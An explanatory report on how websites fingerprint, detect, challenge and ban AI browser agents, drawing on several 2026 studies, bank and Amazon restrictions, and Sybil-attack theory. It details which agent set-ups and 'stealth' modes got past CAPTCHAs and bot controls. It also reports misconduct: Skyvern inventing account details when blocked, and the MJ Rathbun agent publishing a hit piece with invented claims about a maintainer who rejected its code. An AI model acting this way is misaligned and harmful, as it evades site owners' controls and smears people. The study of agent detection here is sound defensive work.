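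The TLS handshake comes next and begins with an unencrypted opening message from the browser. All six agents used browsers built on Chromium, so their opening messages were almost identical. The clearest difference was that Browser Use and Skyvern listed one encryption method first and the other four listed another. Chromium chooses this order based on the computer's hardware, so the difference probably reflects the machines the agents ran on.

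The HTTP headers come next, and they sometimes contradict one another. In 93% of AutoGen's requests, the user-agent string didn't match another header that names the browser. In 89% of Browser Use's requests, the headers that indicate why the browser is requesting a file had combinations of values that no ordinary browser would send.

Once the page loads, a script on it can read the browser's properties, including the screen size, time zone, fonts and number of processor cores. In tests by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent always reported a single font, Calibri, and 13 cores. The script can also record typing, scrolling and mouse movement. The platform can compare evidence from different layers to find inconsistencies. For example, ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V, the shortcut for Windows and Linux.

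### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and replying in a forum. They gave every visitor a private copy of the pages, so they knew who had made each visit. Seven agents made 1,000 visits each: Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. The researchers also recruited 56 undergraduates, who used their own computers and completed 546 runs.

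They then trained a classifier, FP-Agent, on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of a product's visits that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that product, and has a maximum of 1. FP-Agent scored 0.82 using browser properties alone and 0.999 using behaviour alone.

Browser properties did worse because they mostly describe the computer. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome all reported the same properties on the same Mac, so the classifier labelled all three as Atlas.

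Behaviour varied much more between products. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text into forms. Claude for Chrome normally filled a field in one step without pressing any keys. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys, on average 1 to 10 milliseconds apart. The students typed far more slowly and irregularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. They also moved the mouse across the page, whereas every agent's pointer jumped straight to whatever it clicked.

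These habits seem to come from the software that operates the browser rather than from the AI model's reasoning. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a popular browser-automation tool. They expected the agent's pauses for thought to reveal it, and designed several measurements to capture them. Their detector identified every agent session without those measurements, because Playwright produces clicks and mouse events differently from a physical mouse.

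Choudhary and colleagues also found that a conventional bot filter may miss agents. They trained four detectors to separate people from bots, and three classified 30% to 39% of the agent sessions as human. Adding "agent" as a third category solved the problem. However, the bots in the experiment were simulated, so it is unclear whether such a detector could distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary script that uses Playwright.

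Fayolle and colleagues distinguished agents from people and from one another without using behavioural evidence, but that evidence is what made FP-Agent so accurate.

Wang and colleagues also compared FP-Agent with Cloudflare's free service. They switched on its controls for AI bots and sent all seven agents to the site. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six completed their tasks. FP-Agent recognised all seven. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so it probably blocked Manus because Manus identified itself. The result is good evidence that controls designed for declared bots miss undeclared agents. It doesn't show that FP-Agent is better than commercial detection in general, because the researchers didn't test Cloudflare's paid service and had trained FP-Agent on visits by the same seven agents to the same site.

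### How long recognition takes

*Whose Agent Are You?* used pages designed to reveal differences between agents. On one page, a button appeared only when the pointer passed over a panel, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. Another page was a quiz in which the hidden labels on the answer buttons didn't match the visible text. Each of the six agents made 30 visits, and 30 people made one each. The study also included three traditional crawlers for comparison.

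| Evidence from a complete visit | Visits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Request timing | 86% |
| TLS handshake | 77% |
| HTTP headers | 82% |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse movement | 100% |
| All four together | 100% |

The figures for single layers do not show that the classifier never correctly identified Gemini's agent from the handshake alone or the headers alone. That agent's network traces were nearly identical to those of Claude's and ChatGPT's agents.

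After three requests, the combined F1 score was just over 60%. The classifier had hardly any typing or clicking data by then, so it relied mainly on headers and the handshake. A page with one image and one stylesheet takes three requests to load, so a scraper could get a single article before the site could reliably identify it as a bot. The researchers suggest that site owners put a harmless page in front of the content they want to protect. This would give the site more time to observe an agent, but every reader would have to go through the extra page too.

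FP-Agent's accuracy also levelled off only after about one minute when it used browser properties and behaviour together, and after about three minutes when it used behaviour alone. Most of the agents finished their task within three minutes.

### Can behaviour identify the model?

A platform that wants to complain to a model vendor needs to know which model the agent used. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tested whether an agent's actions reveal its model. They ran 14 models through the same agent software, Midscene.js, and gave them questions to answer from Wikipedia and products to find on Amazon. A script recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses, page changes and the time between them.

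The paper's best type of classifier had an average F1 score of 0.73 to 0.79, depending on the task, whereas guessing would score about 0.07. The headline figure of 96% is for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The scores for Claude Opus 4.6 were between 66% and 75%. The most useful clues were how long a model paused before acting and how much its pauses varied. The average score was only 0.27 after ten recorded events and reached 0.72 after about 100.

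The classifiers failed when the agent software changed. Lugoloobi and colleagues also ran six of the models through Browser Use. A classifier trained on one program and tested on the other scored between 0.10 and 0.21, where guessing would score 0.17. Training on both programs restored most of the accuracy. Training on Wikipedia and testing on Amazon, or the reverse, reduced accuracy nearly as much, with scores below 0.30 for the full set of 14 models.

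Suppose a forum tells Anthropic that Claude has been posting spam. If the forum had trained a classifier on its own pages, with the same agent software and 14 models, it could show that the spammer's behaviour resembled Claude's more than the other models'. If the classifier had an F1 score of 0.7 and missed as many Claude sessions as it wrongly attributed to Claude, about 30 of every 100 sessions it attributed to Claude would belong to other models. One match would therefore be weak evidence, but many might justify asking Anthropic to investigate.

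The forum also couldn't rule out that the agent was using a model it had never tested. When Lugoloobi and colleagues left a model out of their classifier's training data, the classifier was often poor at detecting it as unfamiliar. Seed-2.0-Lite was usually among the easiest models to identify when it was in the training data, but when it was left out, the classifier did worse than chance at detecting it as unfamiliar on three of the four tasks. The method also assumes the site has already established that its visitor is an agent.

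Even a correct match wouldn't identify the Anthropic customer responsible. The exact time and text of each post would probably be more useful, because Anthropic could compare them with its own records. For some models, there may be no such records. The researchers ran nine of the 14 models on their own hardware, as any operator can, so the companies that released those models could not have cut off access.

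Lugoloobi and colleagues present their method mainly as a danger to users, because the operator of a malicious site who knows which model is visiting can choose hidden instructions known to work on it.

### When a flag is probably right

Suppose a site receives 100,000 visits, 2,000 from agents and 98,000 from people. Its detector flags 95% of the agent visits and wrongly flags 1% of the human visits, which makes 1,900 correct flags and 980 wrong ones. About one flag in three is wrong despite the 1% error rate, because people make 49 times as many visits as agents.

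The table shows how the result changes with the rate of false flags. The other numbers stay the same.

| People wrongly flagged | Number of people | Number of agents | Share of flags that fall on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58% | 2,528 | 1,900 | 57% |
| 1% | 980 | 1,900 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 1,900 | 5% |
| 0.02% | 20 | 1,900 | 1% |

The rate in the top row comes from an experiment in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026). A combination of several kinds of detector wrongly flagged 2.58% of human visits from the FP-Agent data that were kept out of training. In some of the paper's other tests, the rate was between 3.2% and 7.9%. At any of these rates, the site in the example would flag more people than agents.

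If the site wants at most 1% of its flags to fall on people, it can wrongly flag only about one person in 5,000. Researchers would have to test a detector on about 15,000 people without a single error to be 95% confident that it meets that standard. Wang and colleagues had 56 participants, and *Whose Agent Are You?* had 30. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of people would have about a one in five chance of making no errors on 30 people.

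The participants in the FP-Agent study were all undergraduates, so they weren't typical of a site's visitors. Someone who uses a screen reader may move around a page entirely by keyboard, so the site sees no mouse movement. Dictation software can enter a whole sentence at once, and a password manager can fill in a form in one step. These behaviours resemble traits that identified agents in the study. Nilforushan and colleagues acknowledge that their false-flag rates don't cover people who use assistive tools, privacy extensions or mobile browsers. For some of these people, the rate could be much higher than average. Checking them again on the next visit wouldn't help, because they would behave the same way.

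The test conditions probably inflated the detectors' scores in other ways too. When Wang and colleagues trained FP-Agent on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score from behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser properties raised the score above 0.93, but part of that improvement may have come from recognising the laboratory's computers. Nilforushan and colleagues found that the agents' visits in the FP-Agent study came from only seven devices. They trained a simple detector on the study's browser and header data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 at ranking agents above people when the same devices could appear in both training and testing, and 0.62 on devices absent from its training data.

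An agent's fingerprint can also change. ChatGPT Agent's browser properties varied during Wang and colleagues' study, probably because OpenAI was updating it, and one instruction in the prompt made Claude for Chrome type with keystrokes. *Whose Agent Are You?* did not test whether a classifier trained on one version of an agent recognises the next. Operators can also disguise their agents, and Nilforushan and colleagues built one that passed all the checks in their combined detector. A site that punishes visitors for their fingerprints may therefore catch ordinary commercial agents more reliably than disguised ones.

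These results justify monitoring and perhaps some minor, reversible measures, such as slowing a visitor down, but not banning an account because of a flag alone. In the main example, a third of such bans would be mistakes.

A detector is far more useful for checking visitors who have already done something suspicious than for scanning everyone who arrives, because its flags are much more likely to be right. Suppose that 1,000 accounts exceed a forum's limit of ten automated posts an hour, and that agents run half of them. The same detector would flag 475 of the agents and five of the people, so about one flag in a hundred would be wrong. This assumes that people who post a lot don't look more like agents than other people do, which the forum would need to check.

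### What a fingerprint identifies

FP-Agent classifies agents by product, such as Comet or Manus. *Whose Agent Are You?* provides particularly clear evidence that behaviour identifies the product. Its classifier perfectly separated AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, even though all three ran on the same OpenAI model. Lugoloobi and colleagues could also identify the model, but only for agent software that their classifier had already seen. None of these methods gives the name of the person or company running the agent.

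Browser properties can sometimes show that the same machine has returned. The 56 students produced 57 different sets of properties on their own computers, so many of them would have been recognisable on a second visit. But if an agent runs on a customer's laptop, the site would be recognising the laptop, and could track the customer's own browsing in the same way. A site learns less from the browser properties of agents that run in the cloud. Manus reported the same set on almost 97% of its visits, and those properties belonged to Manus's computers, regardless of who had given it the task.

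An operator with a thousand agents is therefore hard to distinguish from a thousand customers who each use the same product once. Blocking everything that behaves like Browser Use would also turn away harmless users, as blocking a signed address would. The troublesome operator could switch to another product or edit Browser Use's public code. Blocking Comet would at least put pressure on Perplexity, but Perplexity would need more than a fingerprint, such as an account name or a record of the posts, to identify which of its users caused the trouble.

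## What do network blocks and challenges stop?

A site can block or challenge a visitor it suspects of being an unwanted agent without knowing who runs the agent. A block refuses the request, and a challenge is a small test the visitor must pass before seeing the page. Site owners developed most of these measures against scrapers and spammers, before AI models could operate a browser.

### Addresses, names and speed limits

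The narrowest block covers one IP address. The server keeps a list of blocked addresses and returns an error to any visitor using one. A site can also block a range of addresses, or every address that belongs to a hosting company. Few people browse directly from a data centre, but many VPN services route their customers' traffic through one, so blocking a hosting company shuts out those customers too.

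A user-agent filter blocks requests whose user-agent string contains a listed name, such as GPTBot. It can stop bots that ignore robots.txt, but only if they identify themselves truthfully.

A rate limit caps how many requests one address or account can make in a given time. If a shop allows each address 60 pages a minute, an agent that opens six pages a minute stays well under the limit. An office where 200 people share an address, each opening a page every two minutes, exceeds it with 100 requests a minute. An operator who spreads a job over a thousand addresses could fetch 60,000 pages a minute without exceeding the limit on any of them. Rate limits are good at protecting a server from one very fast program, but they do little about a slow agent or an operator with many addresses.

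Blocking an address also affects everyone else who uses it. If Maria runs OpenClaw on her laptop, blocking the agent's address also blocks her own browser and the rest of her household. On a mobile network, the block may affect many unrelated customers. If a home internet provider reassigns the address, the block then affects another household.

Fayolle and colleagues used a commercial reputation service to check the IP addresses of the agents they tested. The service flagged none of the addresses of agents running on the researchers' laptops. It identified 88% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses as belonging to data centres and 14% as having a record of abuse. For Skyvern, which also runs in the cloud but connects through residential proxies, the figures were 1% and zero. A site that relied on this service would have treated ChatGPT Agent, which signs its requests, as much more suspicious than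 Skyvern.

Blocking proxy addresses one at a time is slow and also blocks the households that use them. In January 2026, Google acted against a supplier, IPIDEA, a very large network that relayed traffic through phones and computers, often without their owners' knowledge. Google took legal action to take down domains that IPIDEA used to control the devices, and Android's built-in protection began removing apps that contained IPIDEA's software. Acting against a supplier affects every operator who rents from it, whichever sites they visit, and frees household devices from the network without blocking their owners. But it doesn't identify the operators, who can look for another supplier.

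### Puzzles, hidden checks and computing work

CAPTCHAs began as distorted text that people could read and programs couldn't. Picture puzzles, audio clips and small games followed as programs improved. Some operators pay low-wage workers to solve the puzzles for their bots. Newer products, such as Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile, usually show no puzzle and check the visitor's browser and behaviour instead. They save most people time, but someone with an unusual browser may fail without learning why.

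Proof-of-work makes the visitor's computer do a calculation. Anubis, a free program, sends the browser a piece of text, and the browser tries numbers until it finds one that, combined with the text, gives a hash beginning with a set number of zeros. The site needs only a single calculation to check the answer.

If the hash must begin with four zeros, and each character can have 16 values, on average one try in 16⁴, or 65,536, succeeds. A laptop that makes 500,000 tries a second would need about 0.13 seconds, and an old phone at a tenth of that speed would need 1.3 seconds. A scraper that solved a new puzzle for each of ten million pages would need about 15 days on that laptop, or under four hours on a hundred such laptops. The delay matters even less for an agent that spends several seconds running its model before each click.

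Commercial bot management combines these measures. A company such as Cloudflare or DataDome filters a site's traffic and scores each request on the address's reputation, the browser's fingerprint and the visitor's behaviour. The site owner decides which scores lead to a challenge or a refusal. Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that 22.7% of all websites used Cloudflare in May 2026. The provider sees the same visitors at many sites, which helps it recognise bots, but a person it mistakes for a bot can also be challenged or refused at many sites.

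### Twelve tools and ten clocks

Fayolle and colleagues ran the most direct test of these defences against agents. They built ten nearly identical websites, each with a large clock and a form for posting a message. One site had no protection, and the other nine each had a different defence or combination of defences. A visit counted as a success only if the tool submitted the form with a code the page had just generated, which showed that the tool had reached the live page.

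The researchers used 12 tools. Three were simple downloaders that fetch pages without a browser (cURL, wget and Scrapy), three were tools that control a real browser from a script (Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer), and six were AI agents (OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, BrowserUse, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern). The researchers ran most of the agents with more than one model or setting, for a total of 16 set-ups. They started 1,449 visits between 28 January and 24 February 2026, including 40 made by hand, and 1,383 of the 1,449 produced usable data.

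The table shows how many tools or set-ups got through each defence. The researchers' own visits got through all of them.

| Defence | Simple downloaders (of 3) | Scripted browsers (of 3) | Agent set-ups (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| User-agent filter | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Prosopo (a CAPTCHA) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Anubis | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Turnstile | 0 | 0 | 14 |
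| Cloudflare's free bot controls | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| robots.txt, user-agent filter, Prosopo and Anubis | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| robots.txt, user-agent filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare's free controls | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Turnstile stopped all six of the older tools but only two of the 16 agent set-ups, so its success against ordinary bots greatly overstates how well it stops agents. Anubis stopped only the downloaders, which can't run the script that contains the puzzle. In this test, it helped by requiring a browser, and the computing work the puzzle demands made no visible difference.

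The user-agent filter and robots.txt stopped only Scrapy, which obeys robots.txt unless its operator changes a setting. Cloudflare's free controls let even the downloaders through. The researchers think this happened because the controls act on traffic from known data centres, whereas the downloaders were using a university's addresses. If that's right, the result reflects the university's good reputation more than the effectiveness of the tools.

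Three set-ups passed every defence: OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.5, and Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5. Prosopo stopped most of the others, but the researchers' count of blocks includes 20 attempts in which Claude for Chrome refused to solve the CAPTCHA, citing safety guidelines against getting around such checks. Those blocks depended on how Anthropic had trained its model, and an operator could switch to a model that doesn't refuse.

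A block didn't always end the visit, either. When Prosopo stopped Skyvern, the agent sometimes reloaded the page repeatedly or tried to open an account on Prosopo's own website with invented details. Blocking such an agent may therefore increase the traffic a site gets from it.

These results probably overstate how well the defences work now, because the Claude and GPT models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be better at getting through. But the researchers tested only Cloudflare's free controls, and paying customers have more settings. The table also shows only whether a set-up got through, not how often. One version of BrowserUse passed Turnstile and Cloudflare's free controls on separate sites but failed on the site that combined them, so some of the results may be partly luck.

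Only the researchers tried the defences, on two Linux laptops, so the experiment can't show how much the defences inconvenience real visitors. A shop would need to know how many customers give up at a CAPTCHA before deciding whether stopping 12 of 16 agent set-ups is worth losing them.

### When hiding backfires

BrowserUse and Crawl4AI both offer "stealth" modes that are supposed to make them harder to detect. BrowserUse's stealth mode failed reCAPTCHA and Cloudflare's free controls, but its ordinary cloud version passed both. The ordinary version reached the sites through residential proxies on 35 networks. The stealth version used only three networks, and a reputation service flagged 98% of its addresses as data-centre addresses with a record of abuse. Fayolle and colleagues couldn't tell whether this setup was deliberate or a configuration error.

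Crawl4AI's stealth mode failed reCAPTCHA and Turnstile, which its standard mode passed. The researchers found that stealth mode changed browser details into combinations rarely seen in a person's browser. But it passed Cloudflare's free controls, which had stopped the standard mode, and a third mode called "undetected" passed the combination that included Turnstile and those controls. Stealth modes often made these two products easier to detect, but a site can't rely on this.

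Running on the user's own computer was a more dependable advantage. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome used an ordinary copy of Chrome and the researchers' own internet connection, and every set-up that passed everything ran this way. Cloud agents run on standard machines that look the same on every visit, which makes them easier to recognise. But they weren't always blocked, and Skyvern passed Turnstile despite being one of the easiest agents to identify.

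Blocks and challenges are least effective against an agent on a customer's laptop. A mistake would do the most harm there, because blocking the agent's address or browser also blocks the customer.

### Banks and agents with the right password

In October 2026 several large US banks restricted agents that log in to customers' accounts. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi doesn't allow third-party agents to log in or carry out transactions on its digital platforms. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that agents authorise, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase said it would block agents from client accounts. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Morgan Stanley has begun blocking them too.

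Customers of these banks can't have an agent pay a bill or move savings, but they may still be able to use one for budgeting. Citi's customers can give certain data-sharing services read-only access to their accounts, and Mills reports that most banks allow this kind of access or plan to.

The banks cite security and unsettled liability, but they also have a commercial motive. According to Albu, lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Many customers would want an agent to do this.

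Banks can forbid agents much more easily than they can find them. An agent usually logs in with the customer's permission and password, so the login looks normal. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart, or to know whether the customer had authorised them. Other sources described agents that appeared to act without instructions. This is weak evidence of agents going rogue, because many banks can't tell whether the customer directed an action. Morgan Stanley said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

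A bank that can't find every agent may still be able to leave customers with the losses. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, argues that customers who share a password with an agent can lose the protection of Regulation E, the US rules that limit a customer's losses from unauthorised transfers. Those rules generally don't protect customers who gave someone else the means to use their account, but it is unclear how they apply when the customer gave it to software. If Beliūnas is right, customers have a reason not to share their passwords with agents, even if the bank can't block them.

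### Amazon shuts out Muse

Meta released its AI agent Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* says that the agent runs on its own computer in the cloud, with its own browser and payment card, and asks the user before it spends money. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon asked Meta to leave Amazon's shop out of Muse. Meta didn't, and Amazon blocked the agent on 20 September.

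People who tried to shop with Muse then saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. They could still shop at Amazon themselves or use Muse elsewhere. Amazon complained that Meta hadn't told it about Muse's visits, that Muse didn't identify itself and that it appeared to store customers' login details. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* (Deutscher, 2026) describes Meta's safeguards, which include a second agent that keeps card numbers and passwords away from Muse. But Meta could in theory still see the data in a user's copy of Muse, so Amazon's privacy concern had some basis. Meta was testing a version that would remove that access.

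Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, points out that Muse had no user-agent name for Amazon to list in robots.txt, so Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use instead. The notice shows that Amazon could still recognise Muse at least some of the time, though Amazon's stated reasons don't explain how. Muse's design probably helped, because an agent that always runs on Meta's computers leaves more consistent traces than one that runs on thousands of customers' laptops.

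Amazon wouldn't stop a human assistant from buying things for an employer, so Gruber (2026), in *Amazon Blocks Meta's Muse AI Assistant*, asks how Muse differs. One difference is that a human assistant learns what one household buys, whereas Meta could learn what hundreds of thousands of households buy. Gruber suspects that this is what Amazon really wants to prevent. Amazon also has a competitive reason to block Muse, because it has its own shopping assistant.

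The block put pressure on Meta, which can change how Muse behaves. About three weeks later, Meta started signing some of Muse's requests. The timing suggests that the block was the reason, but nothing published shows this.

### Does blocking punish honest agents?

The main advantage of a block is speed. Amazon blocked Muse 12 days after its release without needing a court's permission, which mattered because an appeals court had just vacated Amazon's injunction against Perplexity (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). A block also works without proof of who the operator is. Even imperfect challenges can make each page much more expensive to fetch if they force an operator to use a full browser and an AI model instead of a simple downloader. Fayolle and colleagues think this expense currently limits large-scale use of agents to well-funded operators, though they expect the gap to narrow.

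Critics reply that blocks fall hardest on agents that declare themselves. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that Amazon added rules against ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot in November 2025, which was simple because OpenAI publishes both names. Declaring itself may not help a shopping agent, either. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves but also confine them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that follows both rules can't reach a customer's account to place an order. Google and OpenAI already sign some of their agents' requests, but TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block their shopping agents too.

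The criticism doesn't apply to every block, since Amazon stopped Muse even though Muse had declared nothing. It applies most to filters that use names and published addresses, and less to challenges, which test a visitor regardless of the name it gives. Still, in tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent failed the Turnstile challenge, while OpenClaw, running in an ordinary browser on one of the researchers' laptops, did not. The researchers suspect that something in ChatGPT Agent's headers caused the failure, but they don't say it was the signature.

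A site can reduce this unfairness by giving useful access to agents that identify themselves. Citi does this to some extent by letting budgeting services that use the approved channel get account data without the customer's password. But Amazon's terms give declared agents access only to public pages, so a developer whose agent is meant to make purchases has little reason to declare it.

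## Does an account ban deter the agent's operator?

Agents that post on forums or contribute code usually need accounts, which a platform can close without affecting anyone who shares the agent's network address. A ban also affects the person who registered the account, who can often change the agent's instructions or switch it off. But that person can usually register again, so the threat of a ban deters them only if they value the existing account more than the misbehaviour.

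### Comparing the loss with the gain

If an operator cares only about money, a ban should deter them when:

chance of detection × loss from a ban > gain from misbehaving

Suppose a spam post earns its operator 2 dollars, the forum catches 30% of such posts, and a replacement account costs 1 dollar. The expected loss per post is 0.30 dollars, which leaves an average profit of 1.70 dollars. An operator who keeps posting until the forum bans the account will make 3.3 posts on average, earn 6.67 dollars and spend 1 dollar on a new account.

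Better detection would deter the operator only if the forum removed spam posts before they earned anything. Otherwise, even if the forum caught every post, the operator would still be paying 1 dollar to earn 2.

A forfeitable deposit works much better. Suppose each new member deposits 20 dollars, which the forum refunds if the member leaves in good standing and keeps if it bans them. A ban then costs the spammer 21 dollars, and the expected loss rises to 6.30 dollars. The table shows the expected loss per post, in dollars, for different deposits and detection rates. A ban deters this operator only where that loss is above 2 dollars.

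| What a ban costs the operator | Forum catches 10% of spam | Forum catches 30% | Forum catches all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1-dollar replacement account | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus a 5-dollar deposit | 0.60 | 1.80 | 6.00 |
| The same, plus a 20-dollar deposit | 2.10 | 6.30 | 21.00 |

Few platforms ask for a deposit, but an account can be valuable for other reasons, such as a good reputation, a paid subscription or years of stored files. An operator can avoid risking these by giving the agent its own new account.

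### How one operator can pose as many

New accounts are easy to get because a platform rarely knows whether two accounts belong to different people. Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* named this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers share work without central control. These networks guard against dishonest participants by giving the same job to several computers, but that fails if one party is posing as all of them.

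A network with no trusted authority to vouch for identities has two options. It can set newcomers a task that one computer couldn't do twice at once, such as a hard computing puzzle, or it can let existing members vouch for them. Douceur proved that both have severe limits:

- A party with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest acceptable member can pass as a hundred members.
- If the network tests newcomers at different times, a single computer can pass under any number of names, because it can finish one puzzle and then start the next.
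- If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for it, anyone who controls three accounts can bring in an unlimited number of fakes.
- If members don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even a weak computer can get separate groups to vouch for separate names. With 100 honest members and five vouchers required, it can pass as 20 newcomers.

Proof-of-work checks like Anubis have the weakness in the second point, since they test each visitor separately.

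An ordinary platform is better placed than these networks because it has an authority, the company that opens the accounts. But the company can stop people from registering twice only if it checks something that each person has in limited supply. A forum that allows one account per email address relies on email providers to limit how many addresses each person gets, and many of them don't. Douceur warned designers about this kind of hidden reliance on somebody else's system.

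### Why free names make newcomers suspect

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a community whose members can change names for free. Members meet in random pairs, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If one cheats a cooperative partner, the cheater gets 2 points and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can look up what each name has done.

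If names are permanent, members can refuse to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round and trust everybody else, including newcomers. If members can freely change names, a cheat can take 2 points and return as a newcomer whom everyone trusts. The whole community could remove the temptation by refusing to cooperate ever again after any cheating, but then one malicious member, or one honest member who hits the wrong key, would end cooperation for everyone.

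A more robust convention is to impose "dues" on newcomers. Established members take advantage of newcomers some of the time, and newcomers accept this because they will be trusted later. Anyone who cheats and then changes names is treated as a newcomer again. Dues can be fairly mild in practice. On eBay, for example, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but send them to an established buyer at once.

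Dues penalize newcomers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. If a share *α* of members leaves each round and newcomers replace them, the community loses about *α*/(2 − *α*) of the benefit of full cooperation, or about 5% when a tenth of the members leave and 11% when a fifth do. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. A forum that distrusts new accounts may therefore be responding sensibly to how easily people can get new names, even though this is unfair to most of the people who register.

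Platforms usually impose delays on new accounts, such as a limit of a few posts a day for the first month. These delays probably deter people more than they deter operators of agents. A person who starts a new account loses a month of normal use. An operator can register a hundred accounts on the same day, leave agents to post harmless comments from all of them unattended, and keep the spares for when the platform bans one.

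Friedman and Resnick also considered charging for each new name. A fee lets the community trust newcomers, but no single fee suits everyone. In their example, members stay for ten rounds on average, and wealthy members care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones do. Cheating once brings 1 extra point. A fee high enough to cancel that gain for a wealthy member would cost a poor member the equivalent of 100 points, ten times what they could hope to gain from joining. The poor member would stay away, and an even wealthier member might still cheat.

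They prefer a plain fee and mention a forfeitable deposit only in a footnote, because somebody has to decide who forfeits a deposit and people on the internet often distrust central authorities. That objection is weaker on a platform whose moderators already decide whom to ban. But a platform that kept forfeited deposits would make money from every ban. It could avoid this conflict of interest by giving them to charity.

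Their preferred solution, a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, is an early version of personhood credentials. An intermediary signs one pseudonym per person for each community, without seeing the pseudonym. People can still register ordinary names, but other members treat those with suspicion.

Ford and Strauss conclude that online accountability usually fails because identities are disposable rather than anonymous. They propose "pseudonym parties", events that people attend in person to receive one virtual persona each. An operator could still lend the persona to an agent, but would risk losing it.

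### The agent that wrote about Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts (Willison, 2026). The agent ran on OpenClaw and submitted the change from its own account, crabby-rathbun, on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects store their code.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the request. The project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code, because its volunteers were struggling with a surge of poor submissions from coding agents. Shambaugh had also set this task aside to give beginners practice, and had spent longer describing it than writing the code would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to use anyway.

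The agent responded by publishing an article of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent had searched his contribution history and the wider internet for material. The article accused him of prejudice, claimed that he felt threatened by AI and presented invented details as fact. The agent then posted a link to the article under the closed request. A second post on the agent's blog, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), listed continuing to contribute among the next steps and added, "this won't stop me".

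The agent later posted an apology but left the article online. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. He knew how OpenClaw worked and could quickly publish his own version of events, but someone without that knowledge might have suffered much more.

Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. He could see the account and everything it had done, but he couldn't identify the operator from either. OpenClaw runs on people's own computers, so no company had a list of its users to search. The agent might have had a profile on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but Moltbook required only an unverified X account to sign up.

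With help from a reader, Shambaugh compiled the account's activity on GitHub. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the article eight hours into that stretch. This was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it didn't identify the owner. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, but the pattern probably reflected when American users were awake, because much of the agent's activity was replies to them.

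The operator came forward in mid-February, still anonymously, and called the project a social experiment. They told Shambaugh, who reports it in the last of his four posts, that the agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's personal data. The operator also said they had switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing.

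The operator told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and otherwise said very little. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported the hostile reaction to its article, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator said they had neither ordered the attack nor read the article before it appeared. They didn't explain why they left the agent running for another six days.

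The operator also shared the agent's personality file, which included a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to back down when it was right. OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had only pretended to be an agent. These estimates depend partly on the operator's anonymous account of events, which nobody could check.

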